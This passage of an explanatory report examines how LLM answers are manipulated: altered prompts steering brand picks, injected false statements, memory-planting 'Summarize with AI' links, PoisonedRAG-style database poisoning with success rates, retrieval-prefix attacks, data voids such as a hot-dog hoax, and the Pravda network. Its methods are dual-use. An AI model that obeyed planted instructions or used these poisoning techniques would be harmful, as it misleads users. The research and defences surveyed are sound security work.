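These models date from 2023 and 2024, and no later study seems to have repeated the test on current ones. A related study, *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), asked three models for their top five skincare brands and found that established brands appeared less often when the question was in Chinese. This again shows that the form of a question affects which brands a model names, but it doesn't show whether swapping in a few synonyms still has a large effect. The 78 points are best read as the largest effect measured on these older models.

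### What users noticed

Lin and colleagues also asked 845 people in the United States to imagine shopping with a chatbot. Each person saw one prompt, either original or altered, and one of the replies to it. The table shows the percentage who picked the target brand and the percentage who listed it among the recommended brands.

| Product | Picked, original prompt | Picked, altered prompt | Listed, original prompt | Listed, altered prompt |
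|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 25.0 | 57.1 | 33.8 | 80.0 |
| Internet provider | 23.9 | 39.1 | 46.2 | 78.2 |
| Parcel delivery | 10.6 | 41.4 | 22.7 | 58.6 |
| Games console | 0.0 | 11.2 | 18.3 | 64.8 |
| Investment platform | 14.1 | 40.3 | 38.0 | 58.4 |
| Laptop | 5.3 | 7.1 | 61.3 | 74.3 |

On average, the share of people who picked the brand rose from 13% to 33%. The increases for internet providers and laptops were not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen prompts with very large gains, so the table shows the method at its most effective. The participants also didn't spend any money.

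Participants also rated the prompts and replies for qualities such as clarity, bias and satisfaction. The two groups' ratings were statistically equivalent in 42 of 48 comparisons. The main exception was the altered games console prompt, which was rated 0.8 points less clear than the original on a seven-point scale. This may be because one altered console question asked for "dissimilar gaming options" instead of "diverse" ones. Nobody saw both versions, so the study did not test whether people could spot the change side by side. In ordinary use, however, they would not have the original to compare with either.

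### Questions altered on the way to the model

A browser extension or a company's proxy server can change a question after the user sends it, without the user seeing the change. Either could also rewrite the answer. However, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) argue in *Injecting Falsehoods* that many companies check whether replies really come from the model but do not check the questions. A false answer caused by an altered question would pass that check because the model did write it.

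They asked the models 3,000 factual questions from three collections, without giving them any documents. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly and altered these in three ways. The first version added an instruction to answer wrongly. The second began with a false statement on the subject, for example crediting Marie Curie with a Nobel Prize that Barbara McClintock had won. The third began with an irrelevant statement taken from another question. The table gives the percentage of answers that were still correct, averaged over the three collections.

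| Model | Instruction to answer wrongly | False statement | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 83 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 70 | 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47 | 76 | 66 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 64 | 56 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 55 | 50 | 78 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24 | 35 | 61 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 50 | 30 | 70 |

The models lost 55% of their correct answers when given the instruction to answer wrongly, 43% when given the false statement and 26% when given the irrelevant one. A model that gives a wrong answer on request is following the instruction, so the first result is less alarming than it looks. GPT-4o mini, which Fastowski and colleagues say may be excellent at following instructions, lost the most. The model cannot detect that someone else wrote the instruction.

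The irrelevant statement is a useful control for the false one. GPT-4o lost the same share to both, which suggests that the false content did little additional damage on average. Phi-3.5 mini lost more than twice as much to the false statement. Llama 3 did better with the false statement than with the irrelevant one, perhaps because the false statement was about the right subject. Chance variation between runs probably explains some of the losses in every column.

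The researchers also tested whether the model's uncertainty could reveal an altered question. One of their measures was entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of every token and rises as the probability spreads over more options:

H = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_i p_{t,i} log p_{t,i}

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_{t,i} is the probability of token i at position t, counting only the ten most likely tokens. On one of the collections, Mistral 7B's average entropy was 0.23 for unaltered questions, 0.25 with the false statement and 0.73 with the instruction to answer wrongly. This makes sense because the false statement supplies one particular wrong answer for the model to repeat, while the instruction allows many.

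Fastowski and colleagues trained classifiers on such measures to warn users about altered questions. Their best average AUC was 94.8%, meaning the classifier ranked a randomly chosen altered question above a randomly chosen unaltered one about 95% of the time. But a warning system based on uncertainty will probably work worst against a plausible false statement, which is also the alteration that lets an attacker choose the answer.

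### A stated opinion and an explicit instruction

An altered prompt can also make the user appear to hold an opinion, or ask the model to argue for one side. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) compared the two. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion and the French Revolution to the angles of a triangle, and put each one to six models ten times. Every prompt stated a belief and asked a yes-or-no question. Half also told the model to focus on evidence for or against the belief.

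When the prompt gave such an instruction, the researchers called answers that followed it obedient and answers that went the other way disobedient. Without an instruction, they called answers that agreed with the user's belief aligned and answers that disagreed misaligned. Refusals and answers that avoided both "yes" and "no" counted as balanced reasoning, which makes up the remainder where a pair of percentages below does not add up to 100.

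| Model | Obedient | Disobedient | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6 | 14.0 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6 | 17.5 | 54.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0 | 25.0 | 56.5 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5 | 27.5 | 47.3 | 52.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 32.5 | 51.0 | 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 51.5 | 48.3 |

The baseline is 50%, not zero. A model that always says "yes" to a question is obedient when the prompt asks for support and disobedient when it asks for a challenge. If r is the obedience rate and the model always answers "yes" or "no", the effect of the instruction is

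p(yes | support) − p(yes | challenge) = 2r − 1

Qwen's rate was 75%, so switching the instruction from "challenge" to "support" raised its share of "yes" answers by 50 points. Stating an opinion had much less influence than asking for one-sided evidence. The same calculation for the user's stated belief gives 13 points for Qwen and close to zero for several other models.

Instructions also changed answers about established facts. The obedience rate was 75% for the angles of a triangle, 68% for gravity and 63% for DNA. These rates include some answers that are easier to defend. When asked to challenge the claim that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, some models correctly pointed out that this fails on a curved surface, although most people have flat triangles in mind. The models tested at both medium and high reasoning effort obeyed about equally often at each level.

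The stated belief had a statistically significant effect on four topics, with alignment rates of 54 to 57%. These small effects are uncertain because the tests treated ten answers to the same prompt as independent evidence. Balanced answers were rare, at most 8% for any model, but the prompts demanded a "yes" or "no", which left less room to explain both sides than a normal conversation would.

### Links with ready-made prompts

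Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies use "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links to open a user's assistant with a prompt the company has already filled in. The prompt includes the request for a summary that the user expects, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Many assistants have a memory, a store of notes that the software can add to later prompts. If the assistant saves the instruction, it may treat the company's wording as the user's own preference.

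Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. In the report's summary, the count is "over 50", across 14 industries including health, finance and legal services. The companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for making such buttons was available, so a company needed little technical skill to try this.

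These counts are good evidence that companies are trying to influence assistants, but they say little about how often they succeed. For a link to change a later answer, several things have to happen, and the overall probability is

p(click) × p(saved | click) × p(recalled | saved) × p(answer changes | recalled)

Microsoft published none of these four values. In its one demonstration, an assistant saved a fictional website as a trusted source. Its story of a finance director who picks a supplier because of a manipulated recommendation is invented. Microsoft reported that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases previously reported behavior no longer occurred. It also sells tools for detecting these links, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as serious. But the sample came from email, so it may have missed many buttons that exist only on websites.

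Laboratory work gives some idea of the last two factors. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) explains that a saved entry can matter more than a single altered prompt because the software supplies it as trusted context whenever a request recalls it, for as long as the entry exists. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested planted entries in several memory systems that already contained ordinary conversations. The entries still influenced answers, but less than in emptier memories, because they competed with the user's other notes for retrieval. In three of the systems, the planted entries also made the assistant worse at recalling the genuine conversations.

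## A few false passages in a database of millions

In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues tested retrieval-augmented generation by planting false passages in a database of several million texts. Five passages per question were usually enough to make the model give an answer that the researchers had chosen. These passages had much more competition than the entries planted in an assistant's memory, which lost some of their influence because they had to compete with the user's genuine notes.

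The attacker in their study picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a wrong answer, such as Tim Cook. The attacker can add passages to the database but cannot read the other texts in it or query the language model. The attacker knows the retriever's internal weights in one version of the test and nothing about the retriever in the other.

### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

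A planted passage has to meet two conditions. The retriever must rank it among the top k passages for the target question (the retrieval condition), and once in the prompt, it must lead the model to the chosen answer (the generation condition).

To work, a planted passage must be retrieved and must lead the model to the planted answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, text that resembled the question but made no claim filled all five retrieved places, yet the planted answer appeared in only 3% of replies. False statements written without regard to the retriever filled about half of the places and succeeded for 69% of the questions. Passages designed to meet both conditions succeeded for 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several texts, the plain false statements succeeded every time. For some questions, then, a person who writes something false about the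 subject meets both conditions without trying to deceive a retriever.

The main experiment used 100 questions from each of three collections, with five planted passages per question and k = 5. The last column of the table gives the range over eight models when the attacker knew nothing about the retriever. The models were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna.

| Question set | Texts in the database | Correct answers without an attack, PaLM 2 (%) | Attack success rate, eight models (%) |
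|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70 | 88–97 |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80 | 93–99 |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83 | 89–96 |

The often-quoted figure of 90% is therefore a fair summary. Knowing the retriever's weights made little difference, and most rates were still above 90%. The scoring method slightly overstated the success rates because it counted any reply that contained the planted answer. In one reply counted as a success, GPT-4 said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours. When the researchers scored the replies by hand, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

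### Why the size of the database matters so little

Let s_k be the similarity score of the k-th best genuine passage for a question q. A planted passage p reaches the model if

similarity(q, p) > s_k

This condition does not depend on the total number of texts. Another million passages about football or tax law would not change s_k, because none of them resembles a question about a library's opening hours. Only more genuine passages on the same question can raise s_k. Five planted passages can be all the model reads, even though they make up only about two millionths of the Natural Questions database.

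Zou and colleagues checked this with a 2018 copy of the English Wikipedia, split into 21 million texts. That is almost eight times the size of the Natural Questions database, but the attack's success rate on the same questions fell only from 97% to 95%.

The number of passages that the model reads matters much more. With k = 50 and five planted passages, at least 45 of the passages it reads are genuine, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. However, the model has to process ten times as much text for every question.

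Rewording the question helped less. A new wording can retrieve different passages, as in the library example, so the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase each question before retrieval. The attack still succeeded for 79 to 93% of the paraphrases. Two designs that judge the quality or relevance of retrieved texts reduced the success rates only to between 73 and 87%, because the planted passages are relevant even though their content is false. An agent that could search repeatedly gave the planted answer for 52 to 72% of the questions, perhaps because further searches brought in more genuine text.

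### Three false passages out of five, then all five

Suppose the library's assistant reads the five highest-scoring passages, and the best genuine ones about Easter Monday score 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.71. The rival bookshop plants three false notices that the branch will be closed, which score 0.85, 0.84 and 0.83. The model then reads these three notices and two genuine passages. Two more planted notices scoring above 0.82 would push out both genuine passages, leaving nothing in the prompt that contradicts the false claim.

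*PoisonedRAG* (2024), the longer technical report on the same experiments, gives the success rates for each number of false passages among the five.

| Question set | 1 false | 2 false | 3 false | 4 false | 5 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

If the library's question behaved like those in Natural Questions, three false notices would succeed 84% of the time and five would always succeed. The overall attack success rate combines these figures with the work of the retriever:

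success rate = Σ_m p(m false passages retrieved) × p(planted answer | m)

In the main test on Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were false, an average of 4.8 out of five per question. If four fifths of the questions had five false passages and the rest had four, the formula would give 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 90% = 98%, close to the measured 97%.

Two false passages out of five were enough for the attack to succeed on 76% of the questions, so the model was evidently not taking a majority vote. One reason may be that a planted passage states its answer outright, while a genuine one may mention the answer in passing or not at all. The system answered only 70% of these questions correctly before the attack, so in many cases the genuine passages probably contained little evidence for the correct answer.

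The 100% result for five false passages is less surprising given the prompt's instructions to answer from the supplied texts and to say "I don't know" if they did not contain the answer. A model that reads five notices of closure and reports that the branch is closed is following the developer's instructions.

### Tests on newer models

All eight models had appeared by the end of 2023, so their results are now dated. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) also objects to tests that fill the whole prompt with false passages, because such tests cannot show whether a model can reason about conflicting evidence. In his own test, he added one false document to the Natural Questions database and gave GPT-5 mini ten passages to read. He kept 921 questions for which the retriever had found at least one passage with the correct answer.

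The false documents came from a method in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which limits the attacker to one text per question. Each document claimed that the sources supporting the correct answer were out of date. In an ordinary one-pass system, GPT-5 mini gave the planted answer to 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly without the false document.

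This is higher than the 48% for one false passage in the older experiment, but the comparison is rough because the planted texts were different. Korn also tried a plainly written false passage. In three of the four system designs he tested, most of the difference between the two kinds of text came from the attack on the other sources' credibility rather than from better retrieval.

With the same model, the success rate fell to 24.4% in a recursive design, where the model writes code to search through a much larger set of passages on the topic. The result therefore depends as much on the whole system as on GPT-5 mini. The choice of model also matters. In a benchmark of 13 attacks that Korn cites, systems based on Claude were markedly more resistant than the others. Korn's study is a single-author preprint, and nobody seems to have repeated it yet.

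*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with passages from the original attack, but added a filter. The filter groups similar passages and removes the most suspicious group. It relies on passages planted for the same question tending to resemble one another. In 896 of 900 cases, the planted passages were closer to each other than to the genuine ones. With the filter, the models gave the planted answer to at most 8% of the questions, but 3 to 10% of the genuine passages were also removed. These rates are for the models with the filter, so they don't show how GPT-5 would do alone. The filter is also meant for groups of planted passages, whereas Korn's test used only one.

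GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 all date from 2025. How models released in 2026 respond to these attacks is still an open question.

### When a model keeps its own answer

When a false passage contradicts something the model learned in training, the outcome depends on how sure the model was, as in the earlier example of two competing tokens. If the model would otherwise give its own answer with probability p, and the planted answer is the only alternative, then

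log odds of the planted answer = effect of the passage − log(p / (1 − p))

If the passage's effect is 3 and p is 90%, the planted answer's probability rises from 10% to 69%. If p is 99.9%, it rises from 0.1% to only 2%. The model would almost always answer correctly by itself in both cases, so a test without documents would hardly distinguish them. The formula leaves out that the same passage may also have less effect when it contradicts something the model has read thousands of times.

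Pham Van and Tran's comparison of methods shows that developers can shift this balance, and an instruction to answer from the supplied texts shifts it toward the passage. Even so, models in the older experiments sometimes kept their own answer. *PoisonedRAG* includes a question about the chemical ion CH₃COO⁻, for which the planted text gave the name "sulfate ion". GPT-3.5 correctly answered "acetate ion", though it may have taken that name from the planted text, which also mentioned it. Zou and colleagues call models' tendency to keep their own answers parametric bias and note that Kortukov and colleagues had observed it in a 2024 study of realistic knowledge conflicts.

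Better evidence comes from medicine, where developers train models to resist misinformation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other remedies, such as duct tape for warts. They gave the model one document at a time, either an accurate page, a misleading page written by a person, or a false document written by a language model. Another model then judged whether the reply agreed with the medical evidence. The table shows the percentage of replies that agreed when the questions were worded neutrally. The last column is for the most damaging of six kinds of machine-written document, which was composed from scratch to support the wrong answer.

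| Model and subject | No document | Accurate page | Misleading page | Machine-written document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | 86 | 95 | 70 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1, other remedies | 89 | 98 | 38 | 4 |
| GPT-5, COVID-19 | 86 | 95 | 80 | 31 |
| GPT-5, other remedies | 82 | 99 | 43 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, COVID-19 | 86 | 93 | 66 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, other remedies | 70 | 97 | 36 | 1 |

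Without documents, GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate on both subjects, but a misleading page lowered its accuracy by 16 points on COVID-19 and 51 on the other remedies. The formula predicts this if the model's knowledge of COVID-19 is more firmly established. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models especially hard to resist pandemic misinformation, though they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that most of the COVID-19 treatments in the set do not work, in which case a model that labels every rumored cure ineffective would also score well.

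The reported margins of about three points for the machine-written documents are too small, because they were calculated as if each document were independent evidence, when the roughly 200 documents concern only 22 or 27 questions.

### Accurate and false documents together

Retrieval systems usually supply several documents, so the researchers also gave GPT-4.1 an accurate page alongside a false document. They used the machine-written documents from the table's last column and the non-COVID questions, worded to lean toward the correct answer. With the false document alone, 1.7% of replies were correct. Adding an accurate page raised this to 39% when it came first and 45% when it came second.

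With no documents, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the same questions correctly, far more than with the balanced pair. The abstract's conclusion from such results, that robustness "can be preserved when helpful evidence is also present", is therefore too optimistic for this pair of documents. On COVID-19, another kind of false document did less harm, and adding an accurate page raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 68% or 77%, depending on the order of the documents.

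The proportions mattered more than the order. When GPT-4.1 read eight accurate passages followed by two false ones, all its replies to neutral questions about the other remedies were correct. With eight false passages of the worst kind and two accurate ones, only 4% were correct, even when the question leaned toward the correct answer. When the researchers let a ranking model choose the ten passages, more than nine were machine-written on average, and GPT-4.1 answered 13% of the neutral questions about other remedies correctly. About three quarters of the documents in that collection were machine-written, so the result shows what happens when false text dominates a collection, which is very different from having a few false passages among millions.

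Two false passages out of ten did no harm in the health study, while one out of ten misled GPT-5 mini in Korn's test. The other passages probably explain much of the difference. In the health study, all eight came from pages that experts had judged accurate and useful for the question, and they stood at the top of the prompt. Korn's test guaranteed only one passage with the correct answer, and his false document included an instruction to distrust it. Protection seems to depend on how many passages clearly support the correct answer, with little added by genuine passages that merely share the topic.

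### Slanted questions and altered retrieval

The health study also varied the question. In one version, the user said their doctor had recommended a treatment and asked how it works. In another, the user said they had heard about the treatment but didn't believe in it. Each version leaned toward the right or wrong answer, depending on whether the treatment works. On the non-COVID remedies, without documents, GPT-4.1 was right 92.5% of the time when the question leaned the right way and 66.7% when it leaned the wrong way. A misleading page lowered these figures to 51% and 33%. An accurate page raised them to 97% and 93%, nearly eliminating the effect of the slant. With the worst machine-written documents, almost every reply was wrong whichever way the question leaned.

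Amirshahi and colleagues' tables contain exceptions to their claim that models always did best on questions leaning toward the right answer and worst on those leaning toward the wrong one. When GPT-5 read reworded misinformation about COVID-19, for instance, it was right 84% of the time with the favorable wording and 91% with the unfavorable one.

Changing the question can also mislead a model, even when every document in the database is genuine. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, placed a prefix of five or ten tokens before questions about actors, basketball players, books and Nobel laureates. They chose the prefix to move the question's vector toward a particular wrong passage, such as one about a different person. That passage then appeared among the top ten results in 20 to 89% of cases, depending on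 the subject and the embedding model, and the model could answer from the wrong person's biography. The attacker doesn't need write access to the database, but must know both the correct and the wrong passage, know the internal workings of the embedding model, and get the prefix into the user's question. All four embedding models were small and open. Classifiers that examined the models' internal activity usually recognized the altered questions.

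### Who can write to the database

The main objection to all the poisoning experiments is that an attacker often has no way to add text to a private database. The researchers placed the false passages there themselves. Even in the Wikipedia test they added text to an old copy, so no volunteer editor had a chance to remove it. A real attack has a further factor:

p(success) = p(text enters the database and stays) × p(retrieved | there) × p(believed | retrieved)

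The experiments set the first factor to 1. For an outsider, it may be close to zero in a hospital system that retrieves only committee-approved guidelines, or in a manufacturer's assistant that retrieves only the company's own manuals. In such cases the objection is strong, and the 90% figure is a poor measure of the actual risk.

The objection is much weaker where outsiders supply some of the text. A recruitment system reads applicants' CVs, a help desk may search old customer messages, and many companies have an internal wiki that any employee can edit. Zou and colleagues list insiders among the possible attackers, and Korn adds attackers who compromise a source that the database copies from. The objection fails almost completely for systems that search the open web, where anyone can publish.

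The word "private" can also mislead, because it usually describes who may read a database. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) classes a system of fine-grained permissions as a protection for confidentiality, and controls on where documents come from as a defense against false content. A company can strictly limit who reads its database and still index every email that arrives from outside.

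An organization that lets false text into its database may not notice. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that their attack had not targeted. When the attacker knew nothing about the retriever, it returned planted passages for 0.3% of these questions, and none of the answers changed. If the library tested its assistant on a random sample of questions, the assistant's accuracy would look normal, and the library would discover the false closing notice only when someone asked about Easter Monday.

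## False claims on subjects that few pages cover: a hot-dog hoax and the Pravda network

Anyone can publish a page that an assistant may retrieve when it searches the open web. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how easily a false claim on such a page could get into an assistant's answers. He spent about 20 minutes writing an article for his own website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", with results from a South Dakota championship that never happened. He ranked himself first, ahead of some invented reporters and some real ones who had given permission. Within 24 hours, as he recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, ChatGPT and Google were presenting the ranking as fact, although his site gets little traffic. Google's Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results,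 both repeated it. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, was reportedly not fooled, according to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026).

Since Germain made up the contest, no assistant could have named its winner without his article or a copy of it. The test therefore shows cause and effect more clearly than many larger studies, in which a model might have given the wrong answer anyway.

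It establishes very little about how often such an attempt works. If n attempts all succeed, the lowest success rate p that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the solution of

pⁿ = 0.05

One success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above 5%. Germain also published an article about traffic officers who excel at hula-hooping, and AI Overviews returned his invented officers when the host of the Scientific American podcast searched during their interview. Two successes in two attempts raise that minimum to 22%. But these figures assume that the subjects were chosen at random, and Germain chose odd ones that nobody else had written about. Claude's result is also hard to interpret, because Claude may have recognized the article as a joke, failed to find it, or not searched the web at all.

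Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to replace Germain as champion by publishing an article that said she had won a later contest in Paris, but the assistant went on naming him. He thinks his claim had more support by then, from a few blog posts and from the BBC article in which he explained that it was false. If he is right, the correction helped to keep the claim in circulation, because a search for the contest can also retrieve articles that debunk it.

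### Data voids

Researchers call a subject like this a data void because so few reliable pages cover it that one unreliable page can dominate the search results. Google's data showed little or no search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, so the subject was easy to dominate.

A void makes both conditions from the poisoning experiments easy to meet. When no genuine passage covers the subject, a planted one competes only with texts about other eating contests or other journalists, and an ordinary article with a matching title will rank above them. The model also has no answer from its training that conflicts with the article. The correct reply is that no such contest exists, but people don't write pages to deny events they have never heard of.

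For the same reason, Germain tells users to expect assistants to do well on Plato's main ideas, which countless sources describe in the same way, and worse on product recommendations, recent news and local businesses. A branch library's holiday hours resemble the hot-dog case more than Plato's ideas, since perhaps three or four pages on the web mention them.

Some voids last only a few days. Until journalists check a false story about a current event, its inventors may have written most of the available text about it. This may explain a case described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims.

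### The Pravda network

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites unconnected to the newspaper Pravda. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and named after Ukrainian regions. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, but hardly anyone seems to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one site.

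The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, found the sites so awkward for people to use that it suspected they were meant for software. It gave the name "LLM grooming" to the mass production of false stories to change what language models write. The evidence for this purpose is indirect. A campaign aimed at chatbots would probably publish a lot and have few readers, but so would a campaign that is bad at attracting people. Members of the project wrote only of a "potential intent" in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

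### One audit finds 33%, another 5%

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Le Chat, Meta AI, Perplexity, Pi and You.com's assistant. The audit tested them on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%, according to Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources*. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

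These percentages match 151, 217 and 82 answers out of 450, the total that 15 stories, ten chatbots and three prompts per story would give. *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, describes a later NewsGuard audit of Australian election claims that did use three styles of prompt: an innocent question, a leading question, and a malign prompt from someone who wants the chatbot to state the falsehood.

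Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure, with only 21 of 416 chatbot answers (5%) supporting the false claim. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers (8%), but the chatbot rejected the claim in 30 of those.

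Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three asked about broad claims that major news outlets had debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five asked about details found only in Pravda stories, such as 13 supposed biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
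| From NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The difference was larger for Copilot alone, which cited Pravda sites in none of its 24 answers about broad claims and in 20 of its 40 answers about obscure details. It cited them in all eight runs of some questions and in no run of others. An auditor could therefore report a citation rate of 0% or 50% for the same product in the same week, depending on which questions the test included. The 416 answers also contain much less information than 416 independent answers would, because repeated runs of one question mostly gave the same result.

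The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the gap in false answers. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral yes-or-no questions. According to the flyingpenguin post, NewsGuard confirmed to reporters at the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it had written its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in them. If a third of NewsGuard's prompts were neutral and produced false answers 5% of the time, the other two thirds would have to produce them 48% of the time to give the overall 33.55%. That is believable, since in the study by Adas and colleagues, asking a model for one-sided evidence changed its answers much more than stating an opinion did.

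Nobody can confirm this without the prompts, which NewsGuard did not publish in full. The studies also tested different chatbots and may have scored doubtful answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they flagged it as disinformation.

All 13 questions in their own study asked about false claims, so "no" was always the right answer, and a chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly. Because the study included no true but equally surprising claims, the 95% of answers that did not support a falsehood could reflect either knowledge or a tendency to say no.

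The results also go out of date quickly. A writer at UTS (2025) retested two of the claims NewsGuard had used that November, in a test the writer calls anecdotal, and ChatGPT and Copilot labelled both false and linked to fact-checkers. Audits like NewsGuard's attract articles that explain why the claims are false, so each audit helps to fill the gaps in coverage that it tested.

### Do gaps in coverage rule out manipulation?

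Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the Pravda citations reflect data voids, with little sign of successful grooming. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites should have appeared for all kinds of questions, not just obscure ones. They add that the network copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whereas someone trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on neglected subjects.

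This is good evidence against one version of the grooming theory, in which the volume of propaganda overwhelms accurate reporting on well-covered subjects. It doesn't separate the two explanations in general, because text can be planted in a void and should work best there, where it has the least competition. The study found that pattern. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) in fact describes grooming as an attempt to influence chatbots by targeting data voids, though a network that publishes millions of articles on everything will also fill many voids by accident.

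Most of the false answers had no visible connection with the network. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and ChatGPT-4o gave three, and neither ever cited a Pravda site. Only the remaining four, about 1% of all answers, relied on Pravda links. The data-void explanation fits the citations well but does not explain the 17 false answers from Gemini and ChatGPT-4o. These may have come from different websites with the same claim, from training data, or from a model guessing "yes". Alyukov and colleagues think the models are unlikely to have invented the claims, because several chatbots supported the same falsehoods and none made up a web address, but they do not rule it out.

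How a chatbot presents a dubious source matters even when it gets the facts right. Of the 30 answers that listed a Pravda site while rejecting the claim, ten referred to "conflicting reports", ten called the claim unverified, and nine linked it to disinformation outlets or campaigns. Only one identified the Pravda site itself as a disinformation outlet. Readers who see "conflicting reports" might well conclude that the claim is partly true.

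### Text retrieved now and text learned in training

News reports about the network often confuse two ways its articles could affect an answer: the model may have been trained on them, or it may retrieve them through a search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) has "training data" in its headline, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes is about "retrieved data". Retrieved text stops influencing answers when the search engine stops returning it, whereas text absorbed in training can influence even an answer that involves no search and lists no sources.

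Timing sometimes shows which route a claim took. A claim that first appeared after a model's training ended can reach an answer only through retrieval or through the question itself. The hot-dog ranking spread within a day, while the weights stayed the same, so retrieval must have carried it. NewsGuard's results are harder to sort. The chatbots that cited Pravda articles had evidently retrieved them, but a false answer without a citation could have come by either route. Alyukov and colleagues recorded citations and let each chatbot decide whether to search, so their study can detect retrieved text only when the chatbot lists it. A more direct test would put the same questions to the same model with its search tool switched on and off:

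effect of retrieval = p(false answer | search on) − p(false answer | search off)

The false answers that remain with the search off come from the weights or from the wording of the question.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), studied the training route by examining Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those articles are a tiny share of the archive, since each monthly edition has roughly two billion items. But the small share alone doesn't rule out an effect, because it takes very little text to fill the gap on a subject that few pages cover.

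To test whether a model had learned an archived text, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence and let it continue. They used the base version, which has not yet been trained to act as a chat assistant. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

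The same test failed for a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although nearly 10,000 of its pages were in the archive. Being in the archive is therefore not enough for a text to end up in a model. The archive stored many articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, without their text. That text loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's software does not do.

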